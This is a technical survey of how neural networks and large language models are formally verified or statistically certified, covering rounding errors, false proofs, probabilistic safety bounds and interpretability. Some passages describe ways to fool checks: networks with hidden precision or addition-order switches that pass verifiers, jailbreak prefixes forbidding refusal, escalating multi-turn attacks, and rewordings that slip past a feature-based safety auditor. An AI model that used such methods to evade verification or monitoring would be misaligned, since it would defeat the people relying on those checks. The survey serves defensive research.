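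Other certificates in the same collection concern how sensitive a text's embedding is to edits. They are sound, but they apply only when a certain inequality holds for the text. In tests using the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the inequality held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30% of short adversarial queries. The certificates therefore apply least often to the inputs an attacker might choose.

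Narrow certificates do not automatically combine into a broader one, either. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for agents that decide whether to act on information from software tools. Suppose an agent is about to pay €90 from an account with a limit of €100. The amount could be wrong by up to €8, which keeps it at or below €98. The account could also be of another type, with a limit of €93, which still allows €90. Each possible error passes when checked alone, but if both occur, the agent could pay €98 from an account with a limit of €93.

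## Does a certificate still hold for the deployed model?

Even a narrow certificate is a proof about a mathematical function that uses exact real arithmetic. The deployed model is a program that rounds most results, adds numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, and often uses lower-precision weights than the ones that were verified. A certificate can therefore be correct for the function but not hold for the program. The verifier is also a program, and bugs in it can make the certificate itself wrong.

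### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, but the next one it can store is 2^24 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, gives the correct sum.

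Because of rounding, the order of the terms matters. In single precision, working from left to right,

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 = 2, but 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

A neuron's input is often a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, and a graphics processor adds parts of it in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the processor handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

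*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the outward rounding used by DeepZ and similar verifiers does not solve this problem. A verifier that adds the terms above in the first order never has to round, so it computes the range [2, 2]. This range contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a program outputs when it uses the second order. Interval bounds do contain the program's result if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the program. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives the lowest or highest result. Sorting the terms by size does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding such an order is NP-hard.

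A cruder bound avoids the search. Whatever the order, the rounding error of a sum of n numbers is at most

(n − 1)·u·(|x1| + … + |xn|),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For 4,096 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.024, and a verifier could widen the range of the sum by that much. The extra width would build up from layer to layer, though. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, u is 2^−8 and the bound for the same sum is about 1,600, which is useless. Keeping the running total in single precision avoids this.

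### Networks built to fool a verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find examples showing that two verifiers were unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, this method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. A 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues instead exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver.

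Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose accuracy depends on the computer running them. They added a hidden switch to a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The switch responds to the precision of the arithmetic or to the order of addition. One version kept its accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but dropped to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% on pictures processed one at a time and 98.11% on pictures processed in batches of ten.

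Szász and colleagues then tried ten configurations of eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and Beta-CROWN. All ten missed the precision switch. All ten caught the easiest of three order switches, and none caught the hardest. Four caught the second, which the team attributed to luck. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the team tested, so it is more of a theoretical threat than the others.

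Somebody has to build such a switch on purpose. In an ordinary network, a different order usually changes the scores very slightly, which matters only when two scores are nearly equal. The risk is therefore small for a developer who certifies their own model, but much greater for someone who downloads a model and its certificate from a stranger.

### Catching false proofs

In the 2023 verification competition, a constraint-based verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark, and nobody had a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

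In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers. They trained small networks to give one chosen point within the allowed perturbation the wrong label by a slim margin, and to give the right label wherever an attack searched for mistakes. They kept only the planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find, which left 206 across 26 networks. In two networks they examined, these points were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 from inputs that the network labelled correctly, while the allowed perturbations were 0.5 and 0.2.

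If a property has a planted counterexample, any proof of it is false. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 such properties on vision transformers. The exact cause is unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over a picture and averages the numbers inside it. Both tools use a library that was written as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. The library's developers fixed the bug.

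The competition now has its own SoundnessBench problems. In 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), all of them had counterexamples, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 set is mixed, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues penalised alpha-beta-CROWN for one result in this set and NeuralSAT for eight. (Their count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples.)

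The vision-transformer results may need to be rechecked. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT got full marks because no tool found a counterexample. This could be a real advance, but ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 127 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and the false 100% in 2023 was also on the vision-transformer benchmark.

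Counterexamples can be doubtful too. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input must lie strictly inside the specified set, and the organisers run it through the network with fixed software on a processor. If an output must stay above 0 and the run gives 0.00005, the result is within the new tolerance of 0.0001. The tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another tool's proof. The organisers' run also has rounding errors, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

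### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists usually requires trust in the verifier. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to back such claims with a proof that can be checked separately. The proof consists of a tree of cases and, for each case, a list of multipliers that lead to a contradiction.

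Take the earlier claim that o = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) is at most 2.5, in the case where y1 and y2 are both at least 0. A counterexample would need o above 2.5 and x1 at most 1, and it would have to satisfy

o − y1 − y2 = 0
y1 − x1 − x2 = 0
y2 − x1 + x2 = 0.

The proof supplies the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. The checker adds the equations and gets o − 2·x1 = 0. A counterexample would need o − 2·x1 to be more than 0.5, so this case contains none. Finding the multipliers can take a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the check fails, the property may still be true, because the verifier may have reached the right answer with a flawed proof.

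Other verifiers can produce such trees. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed a common format for them in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. The format records which neurons the verifier split and leaves the rest to a checker with 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. They tested it on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT with the new checker finished 363 within the time limit, while Marabou with its own checker finished 70. The new checker still relies on Gurobi to solve the linear problem in each case, so a bug in Gurobi could make it accept a false proof.

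Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, remove that dependence for Marabou's proofs. They wrote a checker that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct in Imandra, a theorem prover. The checker takes about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in Lean, treating outside verifiers as untrusted and checking the bounds they export.

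The trees can become very large because every case needs its own part of the proof. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2026) propose proving the property for a simplified network and then proving that the simplification is sound. They describe this work as preliminary. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require checkable proofs in the competition.

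Checkable proofs protect against bugs in the verifier, but not against the switches of Szász and colleagues if the proof describes a network with exact arithmetic.

### Letting a language model write the rules

The average-pooling bug was an error in the rule for a single operation. *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026) uses a language model to write such rules. The user names an operation and an abstract domain, and the model proposes several rules in a small special-purpose language. Another model repairs any invalid code, and then a separate checker based on the solver Z3 tries to prove each rule sound for every possible input shape.

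If the proof fails, the system measures how far the rule is from being sound. Suppose the model proposes that ReLU always gives an output between 0 and 1. This holds for inputs up to 1, but for the interval from 1 to 3 the output reaches 3, which exceeds the proposed limit by 2. The system passes the rule closest to being sound back to the model with a counterexample, and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the system uses a simple rule known to be sound.

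Gu and colleagues report that the fallback was never necessary. Their rules matched hand-made ones for common operations, and some were new. One was for HardSigmoid, a function made of three straight pieces, for which the literature had no DeepPoly rule that was sound for all inputs. The language model's mistakes don't make the result unsound, because Z3 has to accept the rule. But the proof covers only the mathematical rule, so the program that applies it could still contain errors.

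### Weights with fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory and time by replacing each weight with a whole number of steps. With steps of 0.1 and four bits, which allow whole numbers from −8 to 7, a weight of 0.537 becomes 5 steps, or 0.5. A weight of 0.92 would need 9 steps, so it gets clipped to 7 steps, or 0.7. These changes are much larger than ordinary floating-point rounding errors.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the effect of quantisation on a network's outputs. The method passes zonotopes through the original and quantised networks, then bounds the difference between the results. Rounding to the nearest step moves a number by at most half a step, an error that one noise symbol can represent. Clipping would normally need a second symbol, but the paper's rule covers both operations with one and gives tighter bounds.

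On the ACAS Xu networks, this method was nearly 300 times faster on average than the symbolic version of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. A slower version with extra constraints gave error bounds 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's for the two smallest perturbations, but QEBVerif's bounds were narrower for larger ones.

Such a bound can extend a certificate to the quantised network. Suppose the certificate shows that, for every input in the set, the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least 0.5, and quantisation changes each score by at most 0.1. The quantised network's margin is then at least 0.3 on those inputs.

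Quantisation may even help with the order of addition, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which shares this property, as a route to proofs that hold in practice. Many language models store quantised weights but still add in floating point, so they do not get this benefit.

### A language model in service

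A company that serves a language model may change it, or the way it runs, several times after a verifier has finished.

| Change | What it affects | Does the old certificate apply? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision weights | The function | Not by itself | Bound the difference or verify the new model |
| Different batch size or hardware | Rounding errors | Only if the proved margin is larger than these errors | Fix the order of addition or allow for every order |
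| Fine-tuning | The function | No | Verify again or certify a range of weights |
| New system prompt | The input | Only if the input set already included it | Add the prompt to the specification |

The €100 limit on transfers in the previous section survives all four changes, because ordinary code enforces it outside the model.

Rounding to low precision can change an embedding by more than a certificate covers. The GPT-2 tests allowed changes of 0.0005 to 0.002 in each embedding entry. Rounding to bfloat16 can change an entry of about 0.1 by 0.00024 and an entry between 1 and 2 by 0.0039. The program also rounds inside every layer, and a certificate that covers only changes to the embeddings does not account for those errors.

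Services often batch requests, processing several users' requests together, so other people's requests can affect the order of addition, as the batch size did for the digit classifier. A certificate for a whole reply therefore needs a margin at every token that is larger than the resulting rounding errors.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so even a small amount requires a new proof, though some of the old work may be reusable. The proof format of Duong and colleagues does not store weights, so a developer could run the checker on the old proof tree with the new network. If every case passes, the tree is a valid proof for the fine-tuned model. The latest version of the verifier NNV can also analyse changes to the weights, so a developer could certify a range of weights in advance and keep the fine-tuned weights inside it.

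A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message. It doesn't change the weights, but a certificate for the message alone does not cover the prompt and the message together. If the prompt is fixed, the verifier can treat its tokens as constants. In a model that generates text, the vectors at those positions don't depend on anything the user writes later, so the verifier needs to compute them only once. A prompt that includes today's date changes daily, so the specification has to cover each date on which the operator wants to rely on the certificate.

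## What guarantees are available for full-size language models?

The guarantees currently available for a model with 70 billion parameters are weaker than those abstract interpretation is meant to provide. Most methods that work at this size run the model unchanged and analyze the text it produces instead of its layers. Some prove bounds that are certain but apply to only one prompt, while others cover a large population of prompts with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

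### Every answer to one prompt

LLMCHECKER, the model-checking tool of Gross and colleagues, follows the most likely continuations of a prompt and groups the rest together. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the same tree of answers but treats the unexplored part as a margin of error. Its bounds on the chance that an answer breaks a rule therefore account for all possible answers.

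The rule must be a program, called an oracle, that takes a finished answer and returns "satisfied" or "violated". Suppose someone asks an office assistant for Anna's private phone number, and any answer containing the number violates the rule. We count the number as one token to keep the tree small.

1. BEAVER runs the model on the prompt. The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, the number with probability 0.3 and "Anna" with probability 0.1. No answer is finished yet, so the chance of a violation could be anything from 0 to 1.
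2. "Sorry" is the likeliest branch, so BEAVER runs the model again with "Sorry" added. The answer ends there with probability 0.9. This finished answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and is harmless, so the chance of a violation is at most 0.46. Longer answers that begin with "Sorry" share the other 0.06.
3. The number is now the likeliest open branch. The answer ends after it with probability 0.8, which gives a finished violation with probability 0.24. Longer answers share 0.06.

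After three runs, the chance of a violation is at least 0.24 and at most 0.46. The difference of 0.22 is the total probability of the open branches (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.10). These bounds can't be wrong, because every possible answer is either finished and checked or still in an open branch. BEAVER can stop at any point and return the bounds it has. For this rule, it could also count the whole 0.3 as a violation immediately, because nothing the model adds later can remove the number.

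Among methods that expand one branch per run, always expanding the likeliest branch takes the fewest runs to leave no open branch above a chosen probability. If the limit is 0.001, any such method has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above 0.001, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER expands only those.

Model size affects only the time per run. BEAVER could therefore work on a model like Kimi K3, given hardware that can run it. It needs next-token probabilities, so it suits open models and developers who test their own models.

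### Results on models of up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt included instructions designed to break the model's safety training, for example by forbidding it to refuse.

- In the privacy task, the model had to complete an email address, and the oracle looked for any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron company's leaked emails.
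- In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program, and the oracle applied a fixed set of rules for insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model finished a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the result.

A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was provably above 10%, and as safe if that chance was provably at most 10%. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

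| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes per prompt, with 32 prompts in progress at once on one graphics card (two cards for Llama). Wadhwa and colleagues also tried drawing answers at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives bounds that are certain to hold. With the same limit on runs, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts in the toxicity task as random sampling did. Random sampling wastes runs because it keeps producing the same likely answers.

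A prompt that counts as "safe" here may still produce a violation 9% of the time, in which case someone who asks ten times has a 61% chance of getting at least one. The answers were also very short, at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others, and BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the limit as finished.

A much stricter threshold would require an impractical number of runs. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was 0.393 after about 220 runs per prompt, 0.247 after 1,160 and 0.153 after 6,130. If that trend continued, a gap of 0.001 would take roughly 200 billion runs per prompt.

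Harmless answers are often harder to certify because a refusal can be worded in so many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled pieces of reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. In 301 cases, the reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one of them. Each wording of the refusal was too unlikely for BEAVER to explore, but together these wordings made up most of the probability.

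The bounds also depend on how the software picks tokens. The main results use the model's unmodified probabilities. When the software always picks the most likely token, the number of risky toxicity prompts for Qwen3-4B falls from 52 to 31 and none remain undecided. Even with identical settings, two runs gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because rounding in the software that served the model slightly changed the probabilities. So the bounds are certain for the probabilities that BEAVER received, but the verdict on a borderline prompt can change between runs.

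Gross and colleagues do not keep such a margin. They asked how likely Mistral-7B was to use male terms within five tokens of "The player won because", with a threshold of 80% and at most 15 tokens at each step. After about 13 hours and 255,000 states, their tool gave a probability of 0.0365, but the true figure could be far higher because the texts explored may account for only about a third of the total probability. The tool is more useful for finding a likely violation. It found that Gemma-7B continues the opening words of *Lolita* almost verbatim with a probability of at least 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

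### Very rare answers

If violations are rare, the obvious approach is to sample many answers and count. Suppose 1,000 answers contain no violation. If the true chance were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals from counts, rules out every p that would make this probability less than 2.5%. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) = 0.0037

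with 95% confidence. The method needs no access to the model beyond its answers, and the model's size doesn't matter. But the lower limit is 0 until someone sees a violation, and the upper limit falls only in proportion to the number of samples. To get below one in a million, we would need about 3.7 million answers without a violation.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this as a baseline and add a search for rare violations. They average the model's internal vectors over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference as a direction that tends to go with harm. The search then expands branches that are both probable and well aligned with this direction. Whenever it reaches a violation, it adds that branch's probability to a running total. This total is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the chance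 of a violation, even if the direction is a poor guide, because missed violations only make the total smaller.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked for any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no violations and gave an upper bound of 0.052 on the chance of one. The search proved a lower bound of 4.25 × 10^−7, or about one answer in 2.4 million. The true chance could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A list of words is also a crude substitute for a definition of harm. In another experiment, about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the oracle flagged any mention of Scapy, a common tool for network administrators.

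Nazeri and colleagues' search can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the search and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER, it identified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER identified 47. The comparison favors BEAVER because it tests for violations with a probability above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer ones.

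### A described population of prompts

Users send different prompts, so a developer may care more about the model's average behavior over many prompts than about its behavior on one. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a small programming language for describing a population of prompts. A Lumos program draws prompts at random, passes each to the model, has an external judge mark each answer and computes a confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers.

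One program tests models that interpret pictures for self-driving cars. It randomly chooses whether to place a barrier ahead, has a simulator draw the scene, and asks the model whether the car needs to stop. Because the program controls whether there is a barrier, checking the answer only requires comparing it with a known fact. Based on 200 pictures, the model Llava answers correctly between 19% and 30% of the time in clear weather, with 95% confidence. In one case it answered that the road was clear when a barrier was in plain view.

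In another program, the question is whether a right turn is possible, and the correct answer is always yes. Qwen2-VL's interval fell from 78–88% in clear weather to 3–10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety risk, but in the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. That answer is overcautious, which is much less worrying than missing a barrier.

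Lumos programs can also describe whole conversations. In one program, if the model refuses, the next question is a related one further from the harmful goal, and if the model cooperates, the next question is closer to it. A patient attacker behaves similarly, but the certificate covers only this particular strategy.

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER. They drew 50 hostile prefixes for each of ten email prompts, computed BEAVER's bounds for every combination and averaged them. For Qwen3-4B, the average chance of keeping the address private was between 0.52 and 0.76, so the model leaks it at least 24% of the time. When they instead sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. They attribute the difference to those settings, which can make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them. Such a certificate must therefore state the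 settings, and someone who downloads an open model can change them.

Real deployments can have stronger guarantees than statistical certification, though it has been described as the strongest attainable. BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt don't depend on chance in sampling, and a limit on bank transfers enforced by ordinary code holds for every prompt.

### Small changes to a prompt

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for all prompts close to a given one, but the guarantee applies to a modified system, which hides a random part of the prompt, runs the model, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and each run shows 5 of them. An attacker who changes one token affects only the quarter of runs that show it. If the model refuses in 90% of runs on the original prompt, it must still refuse in at least 65% after the change, so the majority vote is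 still to refuse. Changing two tokens affects 45% of runs, which could reduce refusals to 45%, so the guarantee fails. The 90% is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a Llama-3 model trained to cope with partly hidden prompts. The success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

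That figure is a test result, and the certificates that go with it look unsound. The inequality in Cheng and colleagues' algorithm requires the share of refusals to exceed the share of runs the attacker can affect, but leaves out the extra 50% needed to keep a majority. In the example, it would certify the vote against six changed tokens, although an attacker who changes six can affect 87% of the runs. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes the 50%, but multiplies the attacker's share by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1. If that factor is too low, its certificates are too optimistic as well.

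### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

A weighted automaton is a much simpler machine for assigning probabilities to text. It has a fixed number of states with a weight on each, and every token updates the weights through one matrix multiplication. This makes some questions about answers of any length easy. Suppose that at each step an answer continues harmlessly with probability 0.90, ends with probability 0.09 and produces a banned word with probability 0.01. The chance that the banned word ever appears is

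0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.90² × 0.01 + … = 0.1,

and no one has to explore a tree to find it.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) show how to approximate a transformer by a weighted automaton, but only if the transformer has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. They first compute attention one token at a time, keeping running totals for the weighted average. They then record the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, and compress this table into an automaton. They also bound the compression error.

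To compute the totals in the first step, the machine needs the last token's query before it has read that token. With one layer, it could keep separate totals for every possible last token. In a deeper model, this doesn't work because the query depends on the whole text. The table in the second step is also enormous, with about 6 × 10^18 entries for GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer.

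They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's answers follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. The test needs only samples, but their theorem requires it to accept whenever the distance between the two distributions is below a threshold and reject whenever it is above. No finite number of samples can distinguish two distances that are almost equal, so a usable test needs a gap between the largest distance it must accept and the smallest it must reject.

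| Method | What it covers | How certain is the result? | Access needed | What decides that an answer is unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | All answers to one prompt, up to a length limit | Certain, apart from rounding | Next-token probabilities | Any fixed program that reads the answer |
| LLMCHECKER | The likeliest answers to one prompt | Certain for those answers only | Next-token probabilities | A score computed from the text |
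| Sampling with Clopper-Pearson | All answers to one prompt | Stated confidence | Answers | A word list, a classifier or a person |
| Guided search | The violations it finds for one prompt | Certain, but only a lower bound | Probabilities and internal vectors | The same |
| Lumos | A described population of prompts | Stated confidence | Answers, or probabilities if combined with BEAVER | An external judge |
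| Randomised smoothing | All prompts within a few token changes of one prompt | Stated confidence | Answers, plus the weights for Cheng and colleagues' version | The model's own vote to refuse or comply |
| Weighted automata | In principle, all texts | Approximate, with an error bound | The weights of a one-layer model | No safety rule so far |

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

None of these methods gives an upper bound on the risk from the worst prompt a user could write. A low average risk across prompts does little to bound it. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, checks one answer to each and finds no violations. With 95% confidence, the average risk is then at most 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

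Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always makes the model give a harmful answer, and the others never do. The average risk is 0.0001, well within the bound, and the developer's test had a 37% chance of missing the problem. But a user who finds such a prompt gets a harmful answer on every attempt, and finding one doesn't take much skill. A program that tries 50,000 prompts from the same population has a 99.3% chance of finding one, and real attack programs improve their prompts as they go instead of guessing at random.

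The bad prompts may also be too unusual to appear in ordinary use. Even if the developer had drawn the test prompts uniformly at random from all 10^520 possible prompts of 100 tokens, the bound would still allow about 4 × 10^516 bad prompts that always work.

A lower bound on the average is also a lower bound on the worst case. If Qwen3-4B leaks an address at least 24% of the time on average over a set of prompts, then it leaks the address at least 24% of the time on at least one of those prompts. Statistical certificates are therefore better for showing that a model is unsafe against attackers than that it is safe.

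An upper bound is still useful when users aren't trying to elicit violations. If a service handles ten million requests a month like those in the test, the developer can expect at most about 3,700 violations and plan for them. The same numbers can also help a developer choose between models. On the toxicity prompts, the 95% interval for the share that BEAVER finds risky is 14–23% for Qwen3-4B and 90–96% for Gemma-3-12B, so the difference is not due to chance. But such a bound is no longer valid when the requests change. If someone posts a working jailbreak on a popular forum, a prompt that almost nobody used could make up one request in a thousand the next day, and the developer would have to draw a new sample.

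## Could interpretability or AI-written proofs extend the reach?

Sampling gives little protection against the worst prompt, so a developer who wants to rule out unsafe behavior on every prompt still needs a proof. Some researchers hope to make proofs shorter by working out how a network does its task. Others want AI systems to write the proofs. Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal from 2024, would check the model's actions instead of proving the model itself safe.

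### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. (Jason Gross had no part in LLMCHECKER, whose first author is a different Gross.) Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward network and vectors of 32 numbers. With only 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, the team could run them all. On average, the 151 models were right on 99.92% of them.

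The goal is to prove that a model answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly. A proof has two parts: a program that computes b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on every input is a valid but very long proof.

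To find shorter proofs, they used mechanistic interpretability, which means working backwards from a network's weights to an algorithm that people can understand. Their models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is 5, 10, 20, 21, then 21 gets about 77% of the attention, 20 gets 23%, and the other two get almost none. The input 20, 20, 20, 21 is harder, because 21 gets only 53%.

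This explanation makes most of the runs unnecessary. The order of the numbers hardly affects the attention, so the proof can assume the worst order. Mixing two different smaller numbers also can't do more harm than repeating the more harmful of the two. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which supplies the query) and one other. There are about 89,000 ways to choose them.

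Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees. Here are four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Three numbers are enough | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
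| Low-rank | Also simplified matrices for attention and for the path around it | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It still leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. For a safety property, an attacker would try the unproved inputs first.

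### The part nobody can explain

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. One simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next strongest, makes up almost all of the table of attention scores, and the leftovers look like noise. A proof can't rely on the leftovers being harmless, so it has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues bounded them in the low-rank proof only by how far each matrix could stretch a vector, the proved accuracy fell from 61% to 0.0003%.

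Suppose the unexplained parts of a network add 1,000 terms to a score, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If the terms are unrelated, their sum is typically about 0.18 in size, although it could reach 10. If the correct answer leads by 1, the network is almost always right, but the proof fails because it must allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it resembles the way interval bounds widen from layer to layer.

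Vocabulary size is a smaller problem. For a vocabulary of 160,000 and inputs of 100 tokens, a cubic proof would need roughly 4 × 10^19 operations, which a chip that does 10^15 per second could finish in half a day. But this estimate assumes a model that only finds the largest token, and nobody has explained a full language model nearly as completely.

A wrong explanation makes a compact proof's bound worse, but the proof remains sound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test that researchers can apply to any explanation of how a network works, however they found it. Such testing may be the method's main use. Compact proofs can also make certificates more precise where a good explanation exists, but someone still has to write the specification and deal with rounding in the deployed program.

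### Explanations of a stand-in

For large models, people often read the features of a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, instead of the model's own vectors. Ladner and Althoff argue that these readings are unreliable even under harmless rewording. In their example, a safety auditor reads the features for a request about culturing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a slight rewording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

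They measured how often this happens by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing. For GPT-2's autoencoders, in the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to 8 or 9 shared features out of 20, and a full rewrite left about 2. The overlap was higher for Gemma 2 2B, at about 15 features after a synonym replacement and 10 after a full rewrite.

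Some of this instability may come from the model itself. If GPT-2's own computation differs between the two sentences, a faithful stand-in should differ too, and GPT-2's next token did often change after a one-word paraphrase. Stability alone would also prove nothing, since an autoencoder that always produced the same reassuring features would be perfectly stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore want a proof that the stand-in stays close to the model as well as a proof that its main features persist. For their retrained GPT-2 autoencoder, the verifier could still guarantee persistence for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. Even a faithful stand-in might have no feature for some dangerous behaviour, in which case an auditor would miss it.

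A compact proof that relies on an explanation in terms of such features must also allow for the worst-case error between the stand-in and the model in every layer.

### Transformers written as programs

One way to avoid a gap between explanation and model is to use the explanation as the model. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs can do roughly what transformers can learn to do. It works by counting. A program that checks whether square brackets balance needs four rules:

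- count the opening brackets so far;
- count the closing brackets so far;
- report a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets;
- accept at the end if the counts are equal and no violation ever occurred.

For the text "[]][" the final counts are equal, but the third character causes a violation, so the program rejects it.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that has strong verification tools. These tools can then try to prove that two programs accept the same texts, or that one never accepts a text the other rejects, for texts of every length. The general problem is undecidable, so the tools can't succeed on every program. On the paper's benchmarks, finding a program and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

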